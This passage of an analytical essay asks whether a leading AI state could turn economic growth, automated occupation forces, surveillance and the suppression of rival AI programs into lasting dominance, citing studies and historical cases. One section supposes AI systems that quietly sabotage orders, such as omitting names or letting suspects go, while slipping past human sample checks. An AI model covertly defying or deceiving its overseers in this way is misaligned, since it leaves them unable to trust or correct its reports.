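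The United States could also form a bloc with more than half of the world's output by joining with its allies, since together they already produce that much. This would make the allies' consent very valuable. Suppose the United States produces 25% of the world's output, its allies 30% and everyone else 45%. With its allies, the United States belongs to the larger bloc, but if they joined everyone else, it would face a bloc three times its size. The allies could therefore ask for a lot in return for joining the United States, at least until it could pass half on its own. They would also have to consider whether the United States would outgrow them next.

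The equation also simplifies by treating all output as one good. Growth needs roads, robots and lithography machines, and no country makes all of them. Davidson accepts that a leader would lose a lot by cutting off trade. But he imagines that a leader with more than half of world output does so anyway, and that output everywhere falls by two-thirds. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. Davidson thinks a leader in such a strong position could probably negotiate a trade deal that kept it ahead, or could reduce its trade gradually so that its output never fell.

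This reply holds only if both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer be ahead. It could easily suffer the larger loss, because the other countries could still trade among themselves and might include the only makers of some essential machine.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds that the hardest objection to answer is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself, which is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model, it published a graph of how the model's performance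 rose with computing time, and Davidson thinks even that graph made similar systems much easier to build.

When a company sells access to its AI, customers can record the answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Foreign companies can also buy a new robot and take it apart.

To stop all this, a government would have to bar its own companies from many profitable sales, making its country poorer in order to make others poorer still. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies, given its competing companies and its public attachment to prosperity and freedom. He thinks a small group that had seized power might do it, or an American-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. He sees current chip export controls as a start toward the latter.

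Diffusion would be even harder to stop if the new industry developed abroad, as Davidson expects. Like Leicht, he thinks AI would be worth most when combined with factories and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. German workers might therefore use German machines to build robots, following instructions from American AI. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies were competing to sell AI, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit, while a single American seller could take most of it. In either case the factories would be in Germany, where the government could tax and regulate them.

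Some critics think secrets would be easier to keep than this suggests. Most secrets leak today because people change jobs, talk too freely or spy. If AI did nearly all the research inside a few data centers, hardly anyone would know enough to give much away. Copying could also be too slow for other countries to catch up. Suppose the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the usual speed and foreign engineers needed six months to work out how a new product was made. In that time, the leader would have made as much progress as used to take 50 years.

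Foreign engineers would probably have AI too. If they could buy it from American companies, they could use it to copy American products, which should be easier than inventing them. A company that sold both the AI and the products would have good reason to forbid such copying. Catching up would also depend on how long factories take to build. A country that got equally good AI six months late could still catch up if the new industry took a decade to grow, but might never catch up if it took a year. If the runner-up were only a short time behind, suppliers such as ASML could also refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait for the runner-up's AI.

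A leader might also make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's energy and keep it after others had copied its technology. He is unsure whether it could take more than its existing share. Other states that expected this would have reason to resist unless the leader convinced them it would respect their sovereignty.

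### How far ahead the United States is now

Diffusion has kept the American lead in AI models fairly short. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between 4 and 14 months.

The estimates differ because developers and governments use different tests. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of about two months. On GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

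Many news reports give the gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). When all the leading models score above 90 percent on a test, a 3-point difference can represent many months of progress.

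In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models on a test of building web pages and other user interfaces, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

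Tests of hacking ability, which matter more for a contest between states, show a larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could take over the target, and Kimi K3 turned none. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

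At the present speed of progress, a lead of seven or eight months in AI would not let the United States outgrow other countries. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's speed, but only if Chinese models could not speed up Chinese research in the same way.

Countries without leading AI companies are not far behind, because some developers release "open-weight" models that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's article *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. As long as developers keep releasing such models, a government that Washington cuts off from American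 AI can switch to one that is a few months behind, if it has the chips to run it.

### When a head start becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), simulates whether a lead of this size would fade or grow. In the simulation, there are two blocs, a leader and a follower, which do not trade goods with each other. AI can do every job that people do, and nobody loses control of it. The simulation tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it.

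These gaps affect one another. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets used more widely. A richer bloc can also buy more hardware. Copying and market saturation shrink the gaps. In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful, a lead keeps growing if βρ > λₓλ_z. Here β is how strongly use improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality encourages use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would shrink on their own.

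If both gaps would shrink at 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and the advantage grows, even though the follower keeps copying the leader's technology.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the simulation 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range |
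|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the quality gap on its own (λₓ) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Yearly growth of the gap in use on its own (λ_z) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Yearly growth of the hardware gap on its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Effect of use on quality (β) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of quality on use (ρ) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of extra income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| AI's productivity compared with a person's | 1 to 16 times |
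| Length of the head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

The upper limit of 16 for productivity comes from assuming that an AI works around the clock, about four times a human working week, and is four times as efficient as a human. The quality gap can grow on its own (a positive λₓ) if better AI helps its owner build still better AI.

In about a fifth of the runs, the follower caught up or was on course to. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

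| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

Each row averages Sytsma's results for economies where investment responds quickly and economies where it responds slowly. A longer head start widened the gap but hardly affected how often it closed.

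These percentages depend heavily on the range for λₓ, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and whenever λₓ is positive the simulated gap grows without limit. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. The gap reached that size in roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive λₓ and about 5 percent of those with a negative one.

The top of the range depends partly on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma assumed that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra software progress to itself after others copied the rest. If it kept only a tenth, the top of the range would fall from about 0.5 to 0.2. He also notes that followers might catch up faster when they are further behind, in which case the gap would become very large but stop growing. The simulation therefore shows how much depends on Davidson's main uncertainty, but does not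 resolve it.

Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest kind of response was to restrict the leader's access to computing hardware and the supplies needed to expand it. A medium-strength version of this prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of cases where the leader's AI was not improving itself, but in only 6 percent of cases where it was. Responding earlier worked better. Sytsma does not claim that a much richer bloc could force others to obey it, since that would also depend on deterrence and politics.

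### China's rare-earth controls

China has already shown with rare earths how a rival can withhold supplies from the leader. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and robots. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes about the same share of the magnets.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Ford soon had to stop production at a Chicago car plant for about a week, and Elon Musk said the rules were holding up Tesla's humanoid robot. After talks in London that June, China agreed to approve more licenses and the United States lifted new restrictions of its own, including some on chip-design software.

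On October 9, China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, a claim much like the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its blacklist. China's licensing rules from April stayed in force.

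China got concessions that the Netherlands could not have expected, even though ASML's machines are much harder to copy than magnets. China met all three of Dylan's conditions for leverage. The United States could not quickly replace the magnets, it stood to lose much more without them than the modest sum China earned by selling them, and China did not rely on American military protection.

The dispute also shows that Davidson's equation leaves out a country's dependence on inputs that cost little but are essential to production. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and contains $200 worth of magnets. Without the magnets, the factory can't make any robots, even though they account for only 1 percent of the cost. A country with 60 percent of the world's economy could still have to stop making robots because it lacked something that accounts for a tiny share of its spending.

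Such leverage can last for years, but it tends to shrink with use. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mining company and reduced the Chinese share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. AI might help find substitutes or better refining methods, and robots could build refineries faster, though the first robots would need rare-earth magnets too. A Chinese cutoff could stop the United States from pulling away only if it came before the Americans had replaced Chinese supplies.

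## Whether automated forces and surveillance would make foreign rule cheap

A state whose economy had pulled far ahead might still want a mine or a port abroad, or another country's obedience to its rules on AI. It could pay for these or take control of the country concerned. Premise 4 holds that automated surveillance and policing would make control cheaper than concessions. Foreign rule has sometimes been very profitable and has often failed, and the outcome has depended heavily on whether local people would do the occupier's work.

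### Conquest at a profit

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial country. Most scholars had thought nationalism ruled this out, because the conquered would strike, sabotage and fight until the occupation cost more than it yielded. Liberman studied German rule in Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, Japan's empire, Nazi rule in Western Europe, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. As Brooks (1999) recounts in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Liberman found that resistance shrank as the conqueror became more ruthless. He also thought economic development made conquest more profitable, because a rich country has more to take and its conqueror has more ways to put pressure on people.

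His most striking case is France. In 1940 Germany demanded 20 million marks a day for "occupation costs", far more than the occupation cost, at an exchange rate that greatly overvalued the mark. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reports the payments that followed.

| Year | French payments (billions of francs) | Share of French output |
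|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total was 111 percent of France's 1939 output. Occhino and colleagues cite an estimate that Germany raised 40 percent as much from all the countries it occupied as from taxes at home, and that 42 percent of this occupation revenue came from France. France alone therefore added about 17 percent to Germany's domestic tax revenue.

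Germany left the French government at Vichy to raise this money, which it did through taxes, borrowing and printing francs in roughly equal parts. French politicians had concluded that collaboration was a lesser evil than violent seizure. French ministries and the central bank did much of the work that premise 4 assigns to machines, at France's expense.

Liberman leaves out what a conqueror loses in taking a country and in fighting other states that object. For Nazi Germany, those losses were enormous. They would be much smaller for a state with a decisive AI advantage, which could win easily and would have little retaliation to fear.

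Brooks objects that Liberman could study only countries that someone had managed to conquer and hold long enough to exploit. People who fight hard against an invasion would probably also be hard to rule afterward, so Britain in 1940 might have been a much worse investment than France. A state that could defeat anyone could conquer the difficult countries too.

### The expense of the Soviet bloc

Eastern Europe is Liberman's only case from after 1945 and his weakest. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but very little from its other new satellites. Later it subsidized the bloc. Wolf (1985) estimated in *The Costs of the Soviet Empire* that acquiring, maintaining and expanding the whole empire cost an average of about 3.5 percent of Soviet output between 1971 and 1980, equal to 28 percent of military spending. According to Brooks, the Soviet premier was shocked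 to learn in 1988 that subsidies to the Eastern European allies still came to $17 billion a year.

Liberman replied that the allies spent more than this on their own armed forces, so Moscow still gained overall. Brooks doubts that those armies were worth much to Moscow. Soviet troops had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and soldiers from those countries might not have fought for the Soviet Union.

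Moscow needed large-scale military intervention in Eastern Europe only three times, so fighting rebels was not its main expense. *Empire Strikes Back* puts more emphasis on the region's economies, which Moscow had modeled on its own. As they came to rely on Western markets and loans in the 1970s, they also became more dependent on the Soviet Union. Robot soldiers would not have reduced that dependence. Better factories might have, but a ruler whose machines did all the work would have had little use for Polish or Hungarian workers.

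Brooks also thinks conquering the most advanced economies has become less rewarding. Their companies spread production across many countries, rely on foreign partners and earn more from knowledge than from things soldiers can seize.

### Why most occupations fail

Profit is only one reason to control a country. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examines whether occupiers that intended to leave secured their long-term interests at a reasonable cost. Of 24 such occupations since 1815, he counts seven as successes, four as mixed and thirteen as failures. Six of the successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War.

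Occupiers with modest aims did not succeed more often. Seven wanted only to keep a country from becoming a threat, and of these, one succeeded and another had a mixed result. Of the seventeen that also tried to build a new political system and a productive economy, nine had at least partial success.

Edelstein's explanation is that an occupation usually takes years to work, while people resent it more the longer it lasts. The occupation of Japan began with 450,000 troops and lasted almost seven years. He argues that people tolerate such a long occupation if they need help rebuilding, fear the same enemy as the occupier, and believe the occupier will leave. Japan, defeated and in ruins, largely accepted the Americans. Korea had suffered little damage and had just escaped decades of Japanese rule, and the Americans who arrived in 1945 largely failed to win people over.

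The United States had three advantages as an occupier of Germany and Japan: it could offer help with rebuilding, protection from a common enemy, and a credible promise to leave. A dominant AI state could also help with rebuilding, perhaps more generously than any earlier occupier. But it would have trouble offering protection from a common enemy if it had already overpowered every rival, and nobody could hold it to a promise to leave.

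Edelstein excludes occupiers who meant to stay, such as the Germans in France and the Soviets in Eastern Europe. The failed occupations he counts therefore do not refute Liberman. An occupier that never intended to leave would not need to win future goodwill, and it could be as brutal as its own people and machines allowed.

Most occupiers have also needed local politicians to carry out their orders. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, treats these politicians as agents whose own people and other governments may punish them for obeying. Better weapons don't remove that risk. Weisiger observes that a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan. He expects AI could make matters worse, because people who suspect that every message friendly to the occupier is machine-made propaganda may become more hostile to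 the occupier.

### A force of 1.8 million

The number of people an occupier needs depends heavily on the size of the occupied population. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) argues that soldiers have to guard and control the public as well as chase rebels, so a few thousand rebels can tie down a very large force. He compares the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in past operations. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a country of 90 million.

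| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Equivalent for 90 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the surrender | 2.2 | 200,000 |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 510,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 590,000 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 1.8 million |
| Northern Ireland | 20 | 1.8 million |

Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants for a country with serious unrest, or 1.8 million for a population of 90 million. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty in all its armed services, so it could not supply that many even by sending everyone. Troops also need time at home. If each soldier gets a year at home between six-month tours, only a third of the force is abroad at once, and the occupier needs 5.4 million people in total. Local recruits can fill many of the places, as they did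 in Malaya, but only if enough are willing.

The rule is rough. Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and McGrath, in *Troop Density*, finds that the figure of 20 rests on questionable assumptions. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan later used the rule to suggest that Iraq would need 500,000 foreign troops. In the institute's own study of 83 conflicts, outcomes closely followed a different measure, the number of government troops per insurgent, and governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won.

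The number of troops an occupier needs also depends on how it treats the population. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces relying on coercion have needed more troops per inhabitant than those trying to win people's support. An occupier that used automation to avoid making concessions would therefore be choosing the approach that needs a larger force.

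Machines could still make those guards far cheaper. American officials estimated in 2009 that keeping one soldier in Afghanistan cost about $1 million a year. At that rate, a force of 1.8 million would cost $1.8 trillion a year. If a robot guard cost $50,000 and lasted three years, buying 1.8 million of them would cost $30 billion a year. Even if repairs, power and losses raised the total to five times that, it would be less than a tenth of the cost of soldiers.

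Automated forces would save an occupier less if AI also made everything else more productive. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz 2021) points out that a productive state needs fewer people and machines for conquest but gives up more by diverting each of them from other work. If AI made policing and industry both ten times as productive, an occupation would need a tenth as many machines, but each could have produced ten times as much at home, so the occupier would sacrifice the same amount of output as before. That loss would be a smaller share of its income, but a richer state could also afford to buy what it wanted. Buying a mine's output would usually cost much less than governing the country around the mine.

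### Robots in the trenches and on the street

The war in Ukraine has shown how much machines can already do for an army. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Most of these robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, but some have machine guns. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position and its surviving defenders using only drones and ground robots. Later that year Ukrainian soldiers said that an armed robot had held a position for about six weeks, with people servicing it every couple of days.

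Nearly all civilians have fled the places where these robots fight. A machine gun on tracks can hold a trench there because anyone who approaches is probably an enemy, whereas on a street in an occupied city almost everyone who approaches would be a civilian on the way to work or the shops.

Drones can also terrorize a city without bringing it under control. Russian operators across the Dnipro River have used small drones to hunt people in the streets of Kherson, and United Nations investigators called these attacks crimes against humanity in 2025. Many residents have left, but Ukraine still governs the city.

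An occupier also has to guard power stations and check papers, which machines could do soon if they cannot already. Its other tasks include questioning witnesses, settling land disputes and working out which mayor is secretly helping the rebels. If one person could supervise machines doing the work of 20 guards, the number of people needed in a country of 90 million would depend mostly on how much of the work machines could do.

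| Share of the work machines can do | People doing the rest | People supervising machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800,000 | 0 | 1,800,000 |
| 60% | 720,000 | 54,000 | 774,000 |
| 90% | 180,000 | 81,000 | 261,000 |
| All | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

With 60 percent of the work automated, the occupation would still need more people than the U.S. active-duty army has. A great power could manage it with 90 percent automated. If the machines also needed no supervisors, the number of people would no longer be a limit.

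AI may well be able to talk to the occupied population too. It can already translate, take statements and compare thousands of them for contradictions, but people under occupation might not tell it anything useful.

How much cooperation an occupier needs therefore depends heavily on what it wants from the territory. A fenced mine with robot miners and a guarded road to the sea requires almost nothing from the people nearby except that they stay away, but running a hospital system or a chip industry through its existing staff requires their skill and effort every day. Automation would cut the cost of holding territory long before it cut the cost of getting good work out of unwilling people.

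### Surveillance in place of concessions

Watching people used to take almost as many workers as guarding them. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 190,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or about 17 employees and informers for every 1,000 people. Software can now read messages and track faces, which replaces much of the informers' work.

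China offers the best evidence on whether governments provide less for their people when surveillance becomes cheaper. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, considers a government that faces a few radical opponents and many moderate ones. A protest movement needs both to succeed. A government that cannot tell them apart discourages the moderates from protesting by providing universal benefits, such as welfare. If it can identify the radicals, it can arrest them instead and spend less on everybody else.

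Suppose a government keeps a county of one million people quiet by giving each person benefits worth $100, which costs $100 million. If it can use surveillance to identify 5,000 radicals, and watching or jailing each one costs $4,000, repression costs $20 million. The government saves $80 million by switching, and the moderates lose their benefits although they have done nothing.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Chinese counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in counties that did not have it yet. Where the system was in place, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They spent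 less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods. The results held when Xu used several methods to correct for the possibility that officials installed the system first where they expected trouble.

With better repression, the government conceded less, which is the substitution that premise 4 predicts. But the Chinese state was watching its own citizens, through police and officials who spoke their language and had run their counties for decades. Xu's theory also assumes a stable dictatorship in which most people are moderates. In a newly occupied country, many more people might be willing to resist, and the occupier would know much less about them.

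Even accurate surveillance makes many mistakes when it searches a large population for a small group. Suppose that 90,000 people in a country of 90 million belong to the resistance, and that an AI system identifies 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 85,500 members of the resistance and 899,000 other people. If the occupier arrested them all, more than nine in ten prisoners would be innocent. Xu notes that indiscriminate repression can provoke the mass resistance it is supposed to prevent. The occupier would therefore need a much more accurate system or a lot of further investigation.

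*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition prevents unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, the data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places with the most cameras also have the most unrest.

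Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether police AI reduced unrest, because weather affects how likely people are to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had bought more AI. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer people afterward and shifted toward skilled desk jobs, so the AI was replacing some officers.

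The purchases helped pay for better surveillance later. A company that won its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest was producing about 49 percent more software products within two years, including products for ordinary customers. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Some of the effect of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, find that people in China at first follow everyday rules more closely because they watch themselves and one another. They then get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of breaking a rule. An occupier could restore the fear by punishing more violations, but this would be expensive and cause resentment.

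### What frightened people hide

Repression can damage the information that rulers depend on. People who might go to prison for their opinions have good reason to hide them, so a harsh government may not know how much of the obedience it sees is real. Officials who fear bad news pass on less of it. An AI system trained on cautious messages, false reports and censored newspapers could reproduce their errors with high confidence.

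Xu argues that digital surveillance gets around the problem, because people's messages, purchases and movements reveal a great deal that they would never tell an official. This is convincing for finding people who are already organizing, but less so for learning what everyone else would do in a crisis, since most people may not know that themselves. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey with 50 interviews in ten Chinese localities, found that people who became aware of the repressive side of digital monitoring felt worse about it. A government that advertised its surveillance to deter people would also give them a reason to dislike it and to hide more.

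How much this would hurt an occupier again depends on what it needs. A ruler that wants only to stop armed attacks doesn't need to know whether people secretly hate it. One that wants a productive economy has to know which factories are actually meeting their targets and why hospitals are short of medicine, and frightened managers are poor sources on both.

The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but this did not save the East German government. Moscow would not send troops in the autumn of 1989, and on October 9 the authorities in Leipzig decided not to use force against a crowd of about 70,000. The government lacked people willing to shoot, and a government with armed machines might not need them.

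### Whether the machines would obey

Machines might not carry out every order, even though they do not get tired or homesick and have no relatives among the people they police. Developers train values into their models, and an occupier's orders could easily conflict with those values. A machine given such an order might refuse it, or carry it out badly without saying so.

A commander could replace a machine that openly refused orders, but hidden failures are harder to deal with. A surveillance system might leave some names off its lists, and the occupier could wrongly conclude that the district was peaceful.

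The occupier could have people check a sample of its systems' decisions. If the systems made 90 million decisions a day and people reviewed one in a thousand, they would have 90,000 to check, which would take only 3,000 reviewers at 30 decisions each per day. This would work well for finding common errors. But if the systems deliberately let someone go once in a million decisions, that would happen 90 times a day, and the reviewers would see such a case only about once every 11 days and would still have to recognize it as deliberate.

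The occupier could instead train its AI to obey any order, but that would add to the risk of coups and hijacking that comes with any automated army.

Machines can also all fail at once, which people rarely do. When one soldier in a hundred disobeys, the other 99 can carry on. But if 1.8 million robots run copies of the same model, a situation that stops one may stop them all, and a rebel who learns how to create it in one town can use the same method in every other. To reduce this risk, the occupier could use several models and put human officers in charge of the most dangerous units, but it would then need more staff and suppliers and would again depend on people who could refuse.

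## Suppressing rival AI programs for good, compared with winning their consent

A leading state could let other countries govern themselves and still refuse to let them build advanced AI. It would avoid most of the work of an occupation, but it would have to prevent one activity everywhere for as long as a rival program could threaten it. Premise 5 may depend on suppressing rival programs, because a lead that rested on growth alone could shrink as other states copied the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect weaker states to sabotage a leader's AI projects, but here the leader would sabotage theirs.

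### Finding chips and researchers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed plans for policing AI worldwide, which governments would do by treaty. They would look for AI chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, spying, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (these cost about $500,000 in total in 2025).

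The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the higher limit but only about two weeks to reach the lower one. A small group could therefore do some forbidden training without breaking the treaty's rule on chips.

A leader acting without other states' consent would lose several of these methods. Foreign governments would not send it reports or admit its inspectors, so it would have to rely on spies, satellites and its influence over chip factories. Export controls could stop a rival from getting new chips, but the rival's existing chips would keep working for years. The leader would have to disable those with cyberattacks, sabotage or missiles.

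Researchers are harder to deal with. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and Iran still had others. Thousands of people know how to train AI models, and companies and universities have published many of the methods. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research by law and checking compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Those checks would be very difficult in a country whose government was helping the researchers hide.

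### Why the number of sites would grow

Better algorithms let a smaller facility do the same work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast this happens. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

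Suppose that a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train and that ten sites in the world have that many. Suppose also that 100 sites have at least 10,000 chips, 1,000 sites have at least 1,000, and so on. If the computing needed to train such a model halves every 8.4 months, the number of sites the leader has to watch doubles every 8.4 months.

| Time from now | Chips needed for the same model | Sites with enough chips |
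|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 10 |
| 2 years | 14,000 | 70 |
| 5 years | 710 | 1,400 |
| 8 years | 36 | 28,000 |

After five years, training the model would still take about 5,500 chips at the slow end of the range, and about 180 sites would have enough. At the fast end, it would take 10 chips, and about 100,000 sites would have enough. The example leaves out better chips and new data centers, which would both increase the number of sites able to train the model.

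At the middle rate, the model would fit on 16 chips in a little under nine years. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips. If a leader bombed data centers but could not stop the research, suppressing rival programs would get harder every year.

Small sites may gain less than the example assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured improvement may depend on how much computing is used rather than on the passage of time, so a technique that saves a lot of computing in a huge data center might save little in a small one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly examines how much models improved on a fixed training budget and reports a wide range, from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale.

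A leader that feared only being overtaken might tolerate many small sites. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leader would use about 3,000 times as much after five years, so a rival that had only just repeated an old training run would be far behind. But the leader could not ignore even an old model that could help someone design a plague or was likely to escape human control.

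Besides controlling training, the leader has to find every computer that can run a dangerous model once someone has copied it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model of fixed ability by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

### The same risk every year

Suppose rivals start two secret programs a year and the leader stops each one with 99 percent probability. The chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent a year, or 64 percent over 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The same calculation applies if the leader's attacks have a 2 percent chance each year of starting a major war.

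| Yearly chance of war or escape | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |

To keep the 50-year risk near 10 percent, the leader would have to stop 99.9 percent of secret programs instead of 99 percent. If the yearly chance started at 2 percent and halved every ten years as the leader's methods improved, the risk over 50 years would be 32 percent. The yearly chance could also rise as the number of sites grew.

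An agreement would carry the same kind of long-run risk as suppression, because members can cheat or leave. Consent reduces that risk only if it leads fewer states to try to build forbidden AI, or helps inspectors catch more of those that do. The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence on both.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

When the US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. The coalition controlled the air and had months to prepare, but it did not know about most of the program it was trying to destroy.

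The ceasefire required Iraq to accept the inspectors, who destroyed far more of its forbidden weapons and equipment than the bombing had. Iraq also remained under heavy economic sanctions that badly hurt ordinary people, and American and British aircraft patrolled much of the country. The patrols cost the United States roughly $1 billion a year. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return until November 2002.

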